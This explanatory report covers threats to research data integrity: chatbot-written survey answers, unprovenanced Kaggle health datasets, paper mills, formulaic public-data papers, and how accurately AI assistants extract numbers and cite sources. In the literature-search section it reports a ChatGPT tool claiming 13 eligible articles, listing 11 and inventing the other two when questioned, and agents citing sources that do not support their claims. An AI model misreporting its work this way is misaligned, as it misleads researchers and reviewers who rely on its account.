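Surveys that anyone can open from a link are probably more exposed to AI-generated responses than paid panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey, advertised partly on social media, whose organisers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the organisers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

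People also use chatbots to help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Identity checks won't exclude these participants because they are real people, but a study of how people express themselves can't use answers written by a chatbot.

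### Public datasets of unknown origin

Many researchers use data that someone else has put online. Kaggle, a website owned by Google, hosts more than 550,000 user-uploaded datasets, many of them for practising machine learning. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated two Kaggle datasets that purport to contain the health records of people with and without stroke or diabetes. They found no information on when, where, why or how the records were collected. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the provenance items of a standard reporting checklist, according to Gibson's university, QUT (2026).

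Thousands of patients also appeared more than once in the data, and very few values were missing, which is unusual in real medical records, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on its site are legitimate but not meant as primary evidence for medical research. It did not say that these two datasets were synthetic, and nobody has established who or what produced them.

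Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had used one of the two datasets to build models for predicting disease. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and 86 review articles cited the studies. About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Some of the stroke papers gave conflicting sources for the data. Two named clinics in Bangladesh, and another named electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey.

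*Scientific Reports* began retracting the stroke papers in April 2026. In the *Retraction Note* (2026) for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, the editors explain that the authors could not provide more information about the "provenance or accuracy" of the data. All five authors disagreed with the retraction. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) also disagreed when the journal retracted their paper in May. El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) were split over the retraction of theirs, with two in favour and three against. By July, journals had retracted seven of the 125 papers.

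The stroke dataset remained online and in use. An author whose paper was later retracted had defended it by listing 25 other articles that used the same data. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that a July 2026 preprint called the dataset "widely adopted" and said that more than 100 research articles had used it. The preprint took that figure from Gibson and colleagues' warning about the dataset.

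Kaggle did remove another stroke dataset, a collection of photographs that included film stars and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, had complained without success that the dataset was scientific nonsense. He then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal, and Kaggle took the dataset down after the journal complained about copyright.

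Real data can be as unusable as invented data. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites and labelled half of the children as autistic, but nobody could confirm the diagnoses. Springer Nature decided to retract 38 publications that used the photographs, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. Kaggle had removed the original dataset by 2022, but other users had uploaded copies. *Copycats* (2024) found that medical image datasets on such sites are often duplicated, with missing licences and descriptions. A dataset labelled as synthetic could likewise lose its label when someone copies it.

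Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether these cases are typical.

### Few confirmed cases

Strong evidence shows that LLMs can produce convincing false data, but there is very little evidence that published studies have relied on such data. None of the retraction notices for the stroke papers states that AI generated the records. The photographs of children were real, and the podiatry researchers themselves noticed the large number of responses.

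A journal of the American Psychological Association retracted a paper about AI's effect on people's confidence at work, purportedly based on a survey of 1,923 adults. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the journal retracted it because its sole author, who runs an AI company, had refused to share the data with the editors. The refusal is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the author made up the survey.

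The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare. Anyone can look up a suspicious reference, but outsiders usually can't examine a dataset unless the authors share it. Official findings of any kind of fabrication or falsification are also rare. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026) reports that the US Office of Research Integrity made only two misconduct findings in all of 2025.

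Journals can retract papers on less evidence than a misconduct finding requires. The editors of *Scientific Reports* could retract the stroke papers because the authors could not show where the data came from, without having to decide whether the patients were invented, or by whom. The same rule would apply to data from an LLM, though honest researchers who have lost their records could also have a paper retracted.

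## Paper mills and mass-produced papers

Paper mills sold manuscripts with made-up data and recycled images for years before ChatGPT. Generative AI makes some of their work cheaper. It also lets ordinary researchers produce papers far faster. Outsiders often can't tell whether a given paper came from a mill or a lone author with a chatbot.

### What a mill sells, and who buys

Early in 2022 a company in Guangzhou, China, emailed Bernhard Sabel, the editor of a biomedical journal. For every article he published, it offered to pay him $1,000 multiplied by the journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. It also offered to cite the journal in its other papers, which would raise the impact factor. Sabel played along, and *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the exchange.

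The company said it had 100 full-time employees and more than 300 freelancers, and handled over 100 manuscripts a month. It may have exaggerated to win business, but it sent Sabel a list of 98 papers it had helped to publish.

Most customers are students, doctors and scientists whose employers count publications. Beijing's health authorities, for example, have required hospital doctors to publish a fixed number of first-author papers to qualify for promotion. Doctors busy with patients may have no time to do the research. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China in 2022 and 2023, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write one for them, or written one for someone else, according to Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*.

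Richardson and colleagues distinguish mills, which produce the papers, from brokers, who get them into journals. They looked for signs of cooperation at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They identified 45 of 18,329 editors with suspicious patterns, mostly because papers they had accepted were later retracted or criticised on PubPeer far more often than chance would explain. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some of that concentration follows from how the researchers picked the 45. But 25 of them had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group of editors had sent most of their own submissions to one another.

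### Templates and tortured phrases

Mills earn more by writing faster, so they have probably worked from templates. A writer can reuse a sentence such as "Gene A promotes the growth of cancer B by suppressing molecule C" in hundreds of papers by changing the names. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) lists other signs of mill papers, including reused figures, incorrect reagents and co-authors who have never worked together. It also describes the largest clean-up so far, in which the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals after buying Hindawi, a smaller publisher.

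Some suspect papers contain tortured phrases, which are odd substitutes for standard scientific terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". They are produced by software that swaps words for synonyms without regard to context. Guillaume Cabanac and two colleagues described the phenomenon in 2021. Cabanac later found a citation that credited him with a paper he had never written.

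LLMs rarely produce tortured phrases, because the standard term is also the one they are most likely to generate. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* that tortured phrases are uncommon in the newer kind of formulaic paper.

### The steps that AI makes cheaper

Paper mill writers once had to draft or paraphrase every manuscript themselves. An LLM can draft the introduction and discussion, reword an entire existing paper, adapt a template to a new disease, or write the code for a simple statistical analysis. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a mill combines an LLM with a large public dataset, the only limit is how many papers journals can review and accept.

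Singer (2025) writes in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling toward zero. That is plausible for the writing, but Singer gives no measurements. A mill also has the costs of finding customers and getting the paper into a journal, and someone has to pay any publication fee.

### Real data from a public survey

A mill that uses an LLM can invent a dataset or download a real one. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for example, aims to interview, examine and blood-test a new sample of about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. The most recent survey covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the results, and free software packages fetch and prepare them automatically. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that such a respected source gives a paper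 instant credibility.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link one exposure, such as vitamin D, to one health condition, such as depression. They found 341, published in 147 journals between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. Their search only included papers with certain words in the title, so the true number is probably higher.

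Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers published from 2021 to July 2025 that tested the same exposure against the same outcome, in essentially the same population, as another paper. Six papers in one year linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, a summary of diet and lifestyle.

| Year | Single-exposure papers (Suchak and colleagues) | Duplicate papers (Maupin and colleagues) | All NHANES papers (Maupin and colleagues) |
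|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 4 a year on average | 3 in 2021 | 1,944 in 2021 |
| 2022 | 33 | 12 | 2,535 |
| 2023 | 82 | – | – |
| 2024 | 190 (to 9 October) | 198 | 5,182 |

Between 2022 and 2024 the number of NHANES papers doubled, while the number of duplicates grew about 17-fold. Some duplicates may be innocent, since two teams can have the same idea at the same time. But in 67 cases a journal published a pairing it had already published, and its editors could have found the earlier paper with a quick search.

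### Why real data can give worthless findings

Suppose a researcher takes 20 exposures and 10 health conditions from NHANES and tests all 200 pairs. By convention, a result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If no exposure is related to any condition, about 10 of the 200 tests will still come out significant. The researcher can then write 10 papers with false findings, each reporting a single test on real data with correct arithmetic.

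Suppose that 10 of the 200 links are real and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. On average, the researcher finds 8 real links and 9.5 false ones from the other 190 pairs. More than half of the significant results are wrong, and readers can't tell which ones from the individual papers.

Choosing among subsets of the data makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests each unrelated pair of variables in five separate periods and reports any significant result, the chance of a false positive for each pair rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Overlapping periods would raise it less. Suchak and colleagues found signs of such selection in 14 papers about an index of inflammation based on blood counts. Only four used all the available years. Two papers tested the index against diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020,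 though the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. Researchers may have a good reason to use only some years, but readers need to know it.

A researcher who reports all the tests together can correct for their number. Suchak and colleagues did this for 28 papers that each linked a different study's exposure to depression. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

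p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × 0.05 / c, where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value and m is the number of tests. That result and all those with smaller p-values remain significant. With m = 28, c is about 3.93. The 13th smallest p-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. The next two were both 0.008, slightly above their limits, and the rest exceeded theirs by more. So 13 of the 28 findings remained significant.

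That count depends heavily on the method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves out c, would have kept all 28 results because every p-value was already below 0.05. But nobody knows how many tests researchers ran and left unpublished. If they ran 200 and published only these 28, Benjamini–Hochberg would also keep just 13.

Even a finding that survives any correction can mislead, because two things can be related through a third. Three of the NHANES papers in Maupin and colleagues' collection reported that people with low vitamin D were more often depressed. Diaz-Amaya and colleagues found that the link disappeared after they accounted for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers have 15 times as many citations as the one that made these adjustments.

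The participants existed and the measurements are real, so none of this is fabrication. Suchak and colleagues also do not claim that any of the 341 papers came from a mill.

### The same pattern in other datasets

Spick and colleagues extended the search to 36 health datasets. For each, they used the number of papers published from 2014 to 2022 to forecast later counts, then compared the forecast with the actual counts. The actual counts rose above the forecast's 95% range for nine datasets, including NHANES, the UK Biobank, the Global Burden of Disease study and the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of reported drug side effects.

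The number of papers using these nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the forecast of about 11,400. The forecast is rough because it is based on only nine years of counts, and some growth has legitimate causes, such as new data releases by the UK Biobank. But the papers also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The number of papers that mentioned genomics, the comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold, and their titles showed no such change.

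The side-effect reports may be the most dangerous of these datasets to misuse. Doctors and patients submit them voluntarily, so they can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A careless paper could frighten people away from a safe medicine or make a risky one look harmless.

### How many papers come from mills?

Richardson and colleagues gathered 32,786 suspected mill papers from lists that experts had compiled by early 2024. The number published each year was doubling every 18 months, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers, The New York Times (2025) reported. Suspected mill papers were also increasing more than twice as fast as retractions and critical comments on PubPeer, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*. Some of the growth could be due to investigators searching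 more intensely for recent papers.

Using a statistical model, the team estimates that the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number identified, or over 3 million. Scancar and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of more than 400,000 over 20 years. Such a large disagreement means nobody has yet measured the total well.

Scancar and colleagues tried to measure how much published cancer research comes from paper mills. They trained BERT, a language model that can sort text into categories, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and 2,202 presumed genuine papers. The classifier was right 91% of the time. It then flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about one in 100 in the early 2000s to nearly one in six in 2022 (Lagidze, 2026, *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*).

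As with the image detectors, the share flagged is not the share that is fake. The actual share can be estimated from

share of fakes = (f − a) / (s − a)

where f is the share flagged, s is the share of fakes that the classifier catches and a is the share of genuine papers it wrongly flags. An accuracy of 91% on a half-and-half test set fits many combinations of s and a. If the classifier catches 91% of fakes and wrongly flags 9% of genuine papers, only about 1% of cancer papers are fake. If it catches 84% and wrongly flags 2%, the answer is almost 10%.

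Scancar and colleagues set their threshold to keep false alarms low, which favours the higher figure. The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of genuine papers from those years. It might wrongly flag more now if honest authors' writing has become more formulaic.

Sabel and colleagues used a cruder method that ignores the text. A paper gets a point if its corresponding author uses a private email address, works at a hospital, works in one of seven countries with many mill retractions, or belongs to an institution with few publications. It loses points for some features, such as an institution with a large output. More than two points makes a paper suspect. The rule caught 94% of 400 known fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of 400 papers presumed genuine. It flagged 16.3% of a sample from 2023, so the formula gives

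(0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 5.8%

That would be about 107,800 fake biomedical papers a year. It also means two-thirds of the flagged papers were genuine. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which could easily be anywhere from 8.4% to 14.6% because there were only 400 control papers. At those two rates, the share of fakes would be about 9% and 2%, respectively.

Mill papers can influence decisions outside universities. An August 2026 analysis examined nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

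### Honest authors who write in a second language

Many honest scientists also write formulaic English. Someone who learned English from other people's papers may reuse their stock sentences because they are safe, and a classifier trained on templates could wrongly flag the result as paper mill work. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions.

Scancar and colleagues anticipated the problem and included papers by Chinese and Taiwanese authors among the genuine examples. But the 101 papers from China came from four elite journals, and the 600 from Taiwan were among the island's most cited. These papers were probably better edited than an ordinary hospital doctor's would be. The false-alarm rate could be much higher for such a doctor than for the authors in the test set, so the 36% is weak evidence about any individual. Scancar and colleagues describe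 a flag as a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct.

Sabel's rule is harder on such authors. A doctor at a Chinese hospital who uses a private email address gets three points before anyone reads the paper, and falls under suspicion unless something else subtracts a point.

Signs of AI writing are weak evidence that a paper came from a mill. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use from the frequency of certain words and found signs of it in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025. For all of 2025, the figure was 37% for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for the rest. The method can't distinguish a corrected sentence from a fully generated discussion section, and many of the researchers were presumably just fixing their English.

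### Mills, or researchers with chatbots?

Papers based on open datasets have multiplied since 2022, with more duplicates and more uniform titles. These increases do not establish that paper mills or AI wrote the extra papers. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish organised mass production from many individuals using LLMs on their own.

Some of the growth came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, which suggests that AI was not the only cause. Suchak and colleagues counted 33 single-exposure papers from that year, eight times the earlier average. The share of cancer papers that were flagged had reached nearly one in six by 2022, and the Guangzhou company was offering its 100 manuscripts a month before ChatGPT existed. Papers using the different datasets also increased sharply at different times, those using NHANES in 2023 and those using the side-effect reports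 in 2024, as if people were discovering the datasets one after another. Ready-made software and pressure to publish could have started the growth, and LLMs could then have accelerated it.

Shared templates and near-simultaneous duplicates suggest that at least some papers come from organised production. But Maupin and colleagues also describe how duplication can happen innocently, when a researcher new to a field uses an LLM to learn the basics and analyse a public dataset, unaware that others have published the same result. Ordinary academics who are not customers of a mill also submit articles written with AI. Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace in *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that it was "a little bit depressing" to see colleagues do this.

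### Limits on open-data papers

If a paper adds nothing, it may not matter to a journal who wrote it, so several publishers have made rules about the type of study. Frontiers, which published 22% of the papers that Suchak and colleagues found, now requires authors who rely only on public data to add new experiments or further data from their own institution. In a year it rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, including over 3,000 based on NHANES, according to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a MedPage Today report from September 2026.

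The *Journal of Global Health* has issued a reporting checklist for such studies, *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Part of it concerns whether republished extracts from a large public study count as original work. Spick and colleagues suggest, more radically, that journals could treat any simple link between two variables in a public dataset as already available, since anyone can now compute it, and decline to publish it.

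These rules will also stop some good papers. A careful NHANES study can be valuable, and a researcher at a poor university may have no laboratory for the extra experiments. Maupin and colleagues warn that the rules may push weak papers to other journals.

Suchak and colleagues would rather have each user apply for access to the data and print an application number in the paper, so that editors could compare the finished study with the original plan. Applications alone may not be enough, though. Researchers already have to apply to use data from the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, and the number of papers using it still nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.

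### China's crackdown

Authors in China wrote 292 of the 316 single-exposure NHANES papers published from 2021 onward, compared with 2 of the 25 published before that. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes a list of journals that researchers should be wary of, and in 2025 China's supreme court called on lower courts to crack down on paper mills. By October 2026 China was intensifying its campaign against research misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

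Punishing sellers will have a limited effect while hospitals still promote doctors for the number of papers they publish. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, makes the same argument about universities and medical schools in general, which he thinks should stop encouraging mass publication.

Demand also comes from other countries. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns in research*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues point out that mills have different products for different markets. Authors in Pakistan account for much of the growth in papers based on CDC WONDER. US authors published 205 papers in 2022 and 1,309 in 2025 using TriNetX, a commercial network of patient records. Many of these papers were aimed at medical conferences.

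## Numbers that AI assistants take from existing papers

A systematic review of a blood pressure drug may need hundreds of numbers from published trials, such as how many patients each trial enrolled and how far their blood pressure fell. Copying these values into a table is called data extraction, and many reviewers now give part of it to an AI assistant. The correct values are already in print, so anyone who opens the papers can show where the assistant got one wrong.

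If a reviewer asks an AI assistant for a drug's effect in patients with diabetes after 12 weeks, the assistant has to find the trial, read the right table cell or plotted point, and record the number with its unit, subgroup and time point. It may then have to convert the number or pool it with others, and it has to cite the trial. Small chances of error at each step add up to a larger chance of at least one error, as they do for the details of a reference.

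### Finding the papers

Assistants that can search rarely invent papers now, but they miss real ones. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, the tool found 114 articles in PubMed, while researchers using the same search terms found 124. It reported 13 eligible articles but listed only 11, and it made up the other two when the researchers asked about them.

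Long lists seem more likely than short ones to include invented references. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten cardiology papers. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the 11th entry.

Two searchers can also find quite different papers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared AI tools' reference lists with those of human experts. ChatGPT Deep Research and the experts named 333 papers between them, and only 18 were on both lists. The AI tools found some relevant papers that the experts had missed, so the small overlap doesn't mean either list was bad. Someone who pools the trials one assistant finds could still reach a different answer from someone who uses another, even if neither assistant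 misreads a number.

### Text, tables and figures

Assistants copy words more reliably than numbers. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes a system that was more accurate for items such as the country or the drug name than for numeric values. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) did worst on tables, where it usually got the row labels right but not the values in the cells.

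Many results appear only in a graph, so the assistant has to estimate them from the picture. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,066 biology preprints whose authors had posted the data behind their figures. From these data, the researchers computed the exact height of a bar or position of a point and compared it with a model's reading. They put 1,119 questions to 16 models. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. The weakest came within 5% on 28.6%.

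Models often gave the nearest labelled value on the axis instead of the value plotted. Eight of the 16 models gave exactly 4 for a bar that reached 4.99, where the last axis label was 4. Logarithmic axes caused larger errors, because equal distances on them stand for equal ratios. One model read 252.59 as 300, which is close on the graph but 19% too high. Zhang and colleagues chose clear, uncrowded marks, so results on messier figures would probably be worse.

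When the authors have posted their data, the simple remedy is to use the source tables instead of the figures. In a second test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 answered 500 questions from either the figures or the source tables. Its answers were within 5% of the correct value 90.0% of the time with figures and 97.4% with tables, and using tables cost about a quarter as much. The median error among its accepted answers was 0.39% with figures and 0.001% with tables.

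Zhang and colleagues also found eight figures that did not match their authors' data. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading agreed with the figure in all eight cases, so a model that reads graphs well could help reviewers find such mismatches.

### Numbers that lose their context

An AI assistant can copy a number correctly from a paper but misattribute it, for example by reporting the placebo group's result as the drug's.

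Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found that models did moderately well when asked for one property of a study at a time. When the models had to extract the variables, their roles, the statistical method and the effect size together, they almost never got the whole set right. They merged separate findings or attached a number to the wrong analysis, especially in dense results sections.

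AI models also make errors when extracting data on subgroups and time points. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example in which a model extracted a set of 12 subgroup rows in one pass. Eight contained an error and two were missing. A high average accuracy can hide an item that is too inaccurate to use. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, accuracy averaged 92.0% across 23 items but was only 57.6% for the time between a COVID-19 infection and joining the study.

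Units are easy to lose because authors often state them only once, in a heading or a note. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested small open models on company accounts, where "in millions" may appear only at the top of the page. Errors of scale or unit made up 57% of the models' confident wrong answers in the basic set-up. Requiring a word-for-word quotation caught many errors, but most of those it missed came from the correct line. A quotation shows that the number is in the source, but a reviewer also needs to know its unit and scale.

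### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one pooled estimate. In the simplest version, each study's weight is

w = 1 / variance of its result

so that precise studies count for more. To calculate the variance, a reviewer usually needs each group's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much individual patients differ. Many papers print the standard error (SE) of the group's average instead. For a group of n patients, SE = SD/√n. Both can appear after a ± sign, and sometimes only a footnote tells the reader which one it is.

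Suppose three trials each give a drug to 50 patients and a placebo to another 50. Blood pressure has an SD of 10 mmHg in every group, and the drug lowers it by 1, 2 and 6 mmHg more than the placebo. The variance of each difference is 10²/50 + 10²/50 = 4, so each trial has a weight of 0.25. The pooled reduction is 3.0 mmHg.

The third paper reports the standard error, which is 10/√50 = 1.41, and the assistant enters it as the standard deviation. The variance becomes 1.41²/50 + 1.41²/50 = 0.08, and the weight becomes 1/0.08 = 12.5, which is 50 times too large.

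| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Pooled reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mmHg | 1 | 2 | 6 | |
| Share of weight, correct SDs | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Share of weight, SE entered as SD | 1.9% | 1.9% | 96.2% | 5.8 (5.3 to 6.4) |

One wrong entry nearly doubles the estimate and makes it look far more certain. The error multiplies the trial's weight by the number of patients per group, so the same mistake distorts the estimate more in a larger trial.

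Many reviews use a random-effects model, which estimates how much the true effect varies between trials and adds that to each trial's variance. This reduces the mistake's influence on the pooled result. With the common DerSimonian–Laird method, trial 3 would get 43% of the weight and the pooled reduction would be 3.4 mmHg. But reviewers often divide each difference by its SD when trials use different scales, and then the mistake also increases trial 3's standardized effect from 0.6 to 4.2. A person can catch the mistake by noticing that one SD is a seventh of the others.

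Pooling is less of a concern when the inputs are right. *Large language models are comparable with commonly used statistical software* reports that GPT-5.1 matched standard software when it started from tables that people had prepared. *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses* found tiny differences for yes-or-no outcomes but a median difference of 8.6% for continuous ones. That is a large difference, because the same data and method should give the same answer, so pooling is safer in statistical software.

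Missing studies also distort a pooled estimate. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tested six open models on 90 papers about intercropping (growing crops together). The models produced no output for between 4 and 44 of the papers, depending on the model and set-up.

### AI compared with human extractors

People also make many extraction errors. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It compared two processes on the same 63 studies, drawn from six systematic reviews that were already under way. In one, people did all the work. In the other, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked the result. Major errors affected 2.7% of items in the human-only process and 2.5% in the AI-assisted one. Missed items were the most common error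 in both. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a similar but much smaller trial of LEADS, a model built for medical papers. Two medical researchers did half their extraction tasks with its suggestions and half without. They were more accurate with the suggestions and took 83 seconds per task instead of 114.

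AI extraction without a human check generally had higher error rates. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 items from eight studies of knee surgery. The AI got 25.4% of cost figures wrong in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which covers health economics.

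| Who extracted the data | Amount | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| People only (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 9,341 items | 11.0% |
| Claude with a human check (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 9,341 items | 9.0% |
| Researchers without LEADS | 360 tasks | 20% |
| Researchers with LEADS | 360 tasks | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 alone (Vivekanantha and colleagues) | 384 items | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone (Vivekanantha and colleagues) | 384 items | 15.1% |
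| o3 alone, insomnia trials | 5 trials | 24.7% |
| AI tool, health economics | – | 27.1% |

Rates from different studies aren't comparable, because some studies use harder questions or stricter scoring. More than half of GPT-5.2's faults, for instance, were partly right answers, often because the model had left out a minor detail. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* found that 4.3% of the tool's entries deviated from the human ones and another 45.7% matched only in part.

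AI models can get a perfect score on data extraction when the questions are easy. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, criticised a study that reported 100% accuracy for o3. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in fields such as place and time. Every answer was in the abstract, and none was a quantitative result.

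Vivekanantha and colleagues suggest running two models and having a person verify the results. They report that at least one model was fully right on 365 of the 384 items (95.1%), but the counts in their table add up to 339 (88.3%). In the same table, the models received different grades on 26 items, which a comparison of their answers would probably flag. Both were wrong or both were incomplete on another 43, and a comparison would miss any of these where they gave the same faulty answer.

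Most of these studies treat a human extraction as the correct answer, but human extractions are sometimes wrong. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, compared three models' output with the data from published reviews and sorted 1,003 discrepancies by cause. The models were at fault in 30%, and the human table was wrong, blank or falsely marked "not reported" in 27%. Most of the rest came from unclear instructions, or from unstated conventions such as reading a value off a graph. Kosuri and colleagues deliberately chose many studies with low scores, so these percentages are shares of the disagreements, not error rates.

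Of the 298 model errors, 160 were values placed in the wrong context, such as the wrong treatment group or time point, and 138 were omissions. The choice between Claude, GPT and Gemini made little difference, but the instructions sometimes mattered far more. On one form about cancer tests, removing the hints, rules and examples cut Claude's score from 0.72 to 0.25 out of 1.

### Does the source exist, does it support the sentence, do the numbers match?

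A researcher may ask an assistant for a written report on the literature instead of a table. Auditors can check whether each source cited in the report exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the numbers in that sentence match the source. A good result on one of these checks is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

Citing a source that exists is now the easiest part of citation for AI assistants to get right. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had agents with access to medical databases answer open research questions, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, between 94% and 100% of the cited links opened.

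Citations are much less reliable at supporting the claims they are attached to. Of the citations that led to a paper, 15.9% did not support the claim, according to Jeong's automated judge. With a judge from a different model family, the figure was 10.6%. One agent wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective, which is roughly correct, but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

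Onweller and colleagues scored cited pages separately for relevance and factual support. For the commercial models, 81% to 96% of cited pages were about the right subject, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts in the sentence that cited them. The gap grew when the models searched more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%.

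These scores may be too harsh. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some the source may not have been meant to support. In an earlier benchmark described by Rao and colleagues, support rates were 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

Onweller and colleagues' factual score combines numbers with dates and other facts, so it doesn't measure how often the numbers alone match. The nearest separate measure comes from finance. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims that four AI agents made in investment memos. The sources contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims. For the three agents with a full breakdown here (Codex, Claude and DeepSeek), wrong values accounted for 61% to 88% of the contradictions,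 or about 1% of all claims.

That is encouraging, but many of the claims presumably contained no number, so the error rate among numbers must be higher. The checkers could not verify another 5% to 11% of claims. The agents also worked from a supplied set of documents, whereas an assistant reviewing the scientific literature must first find the right ones.

### Why published accuracy figures are out of date

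In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated LLMs, the latest dated 28 November 2026. The median model was 474 days old when its evaluation was published. Gabashvili counted only the newest model in each publication, so any others were older. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release.

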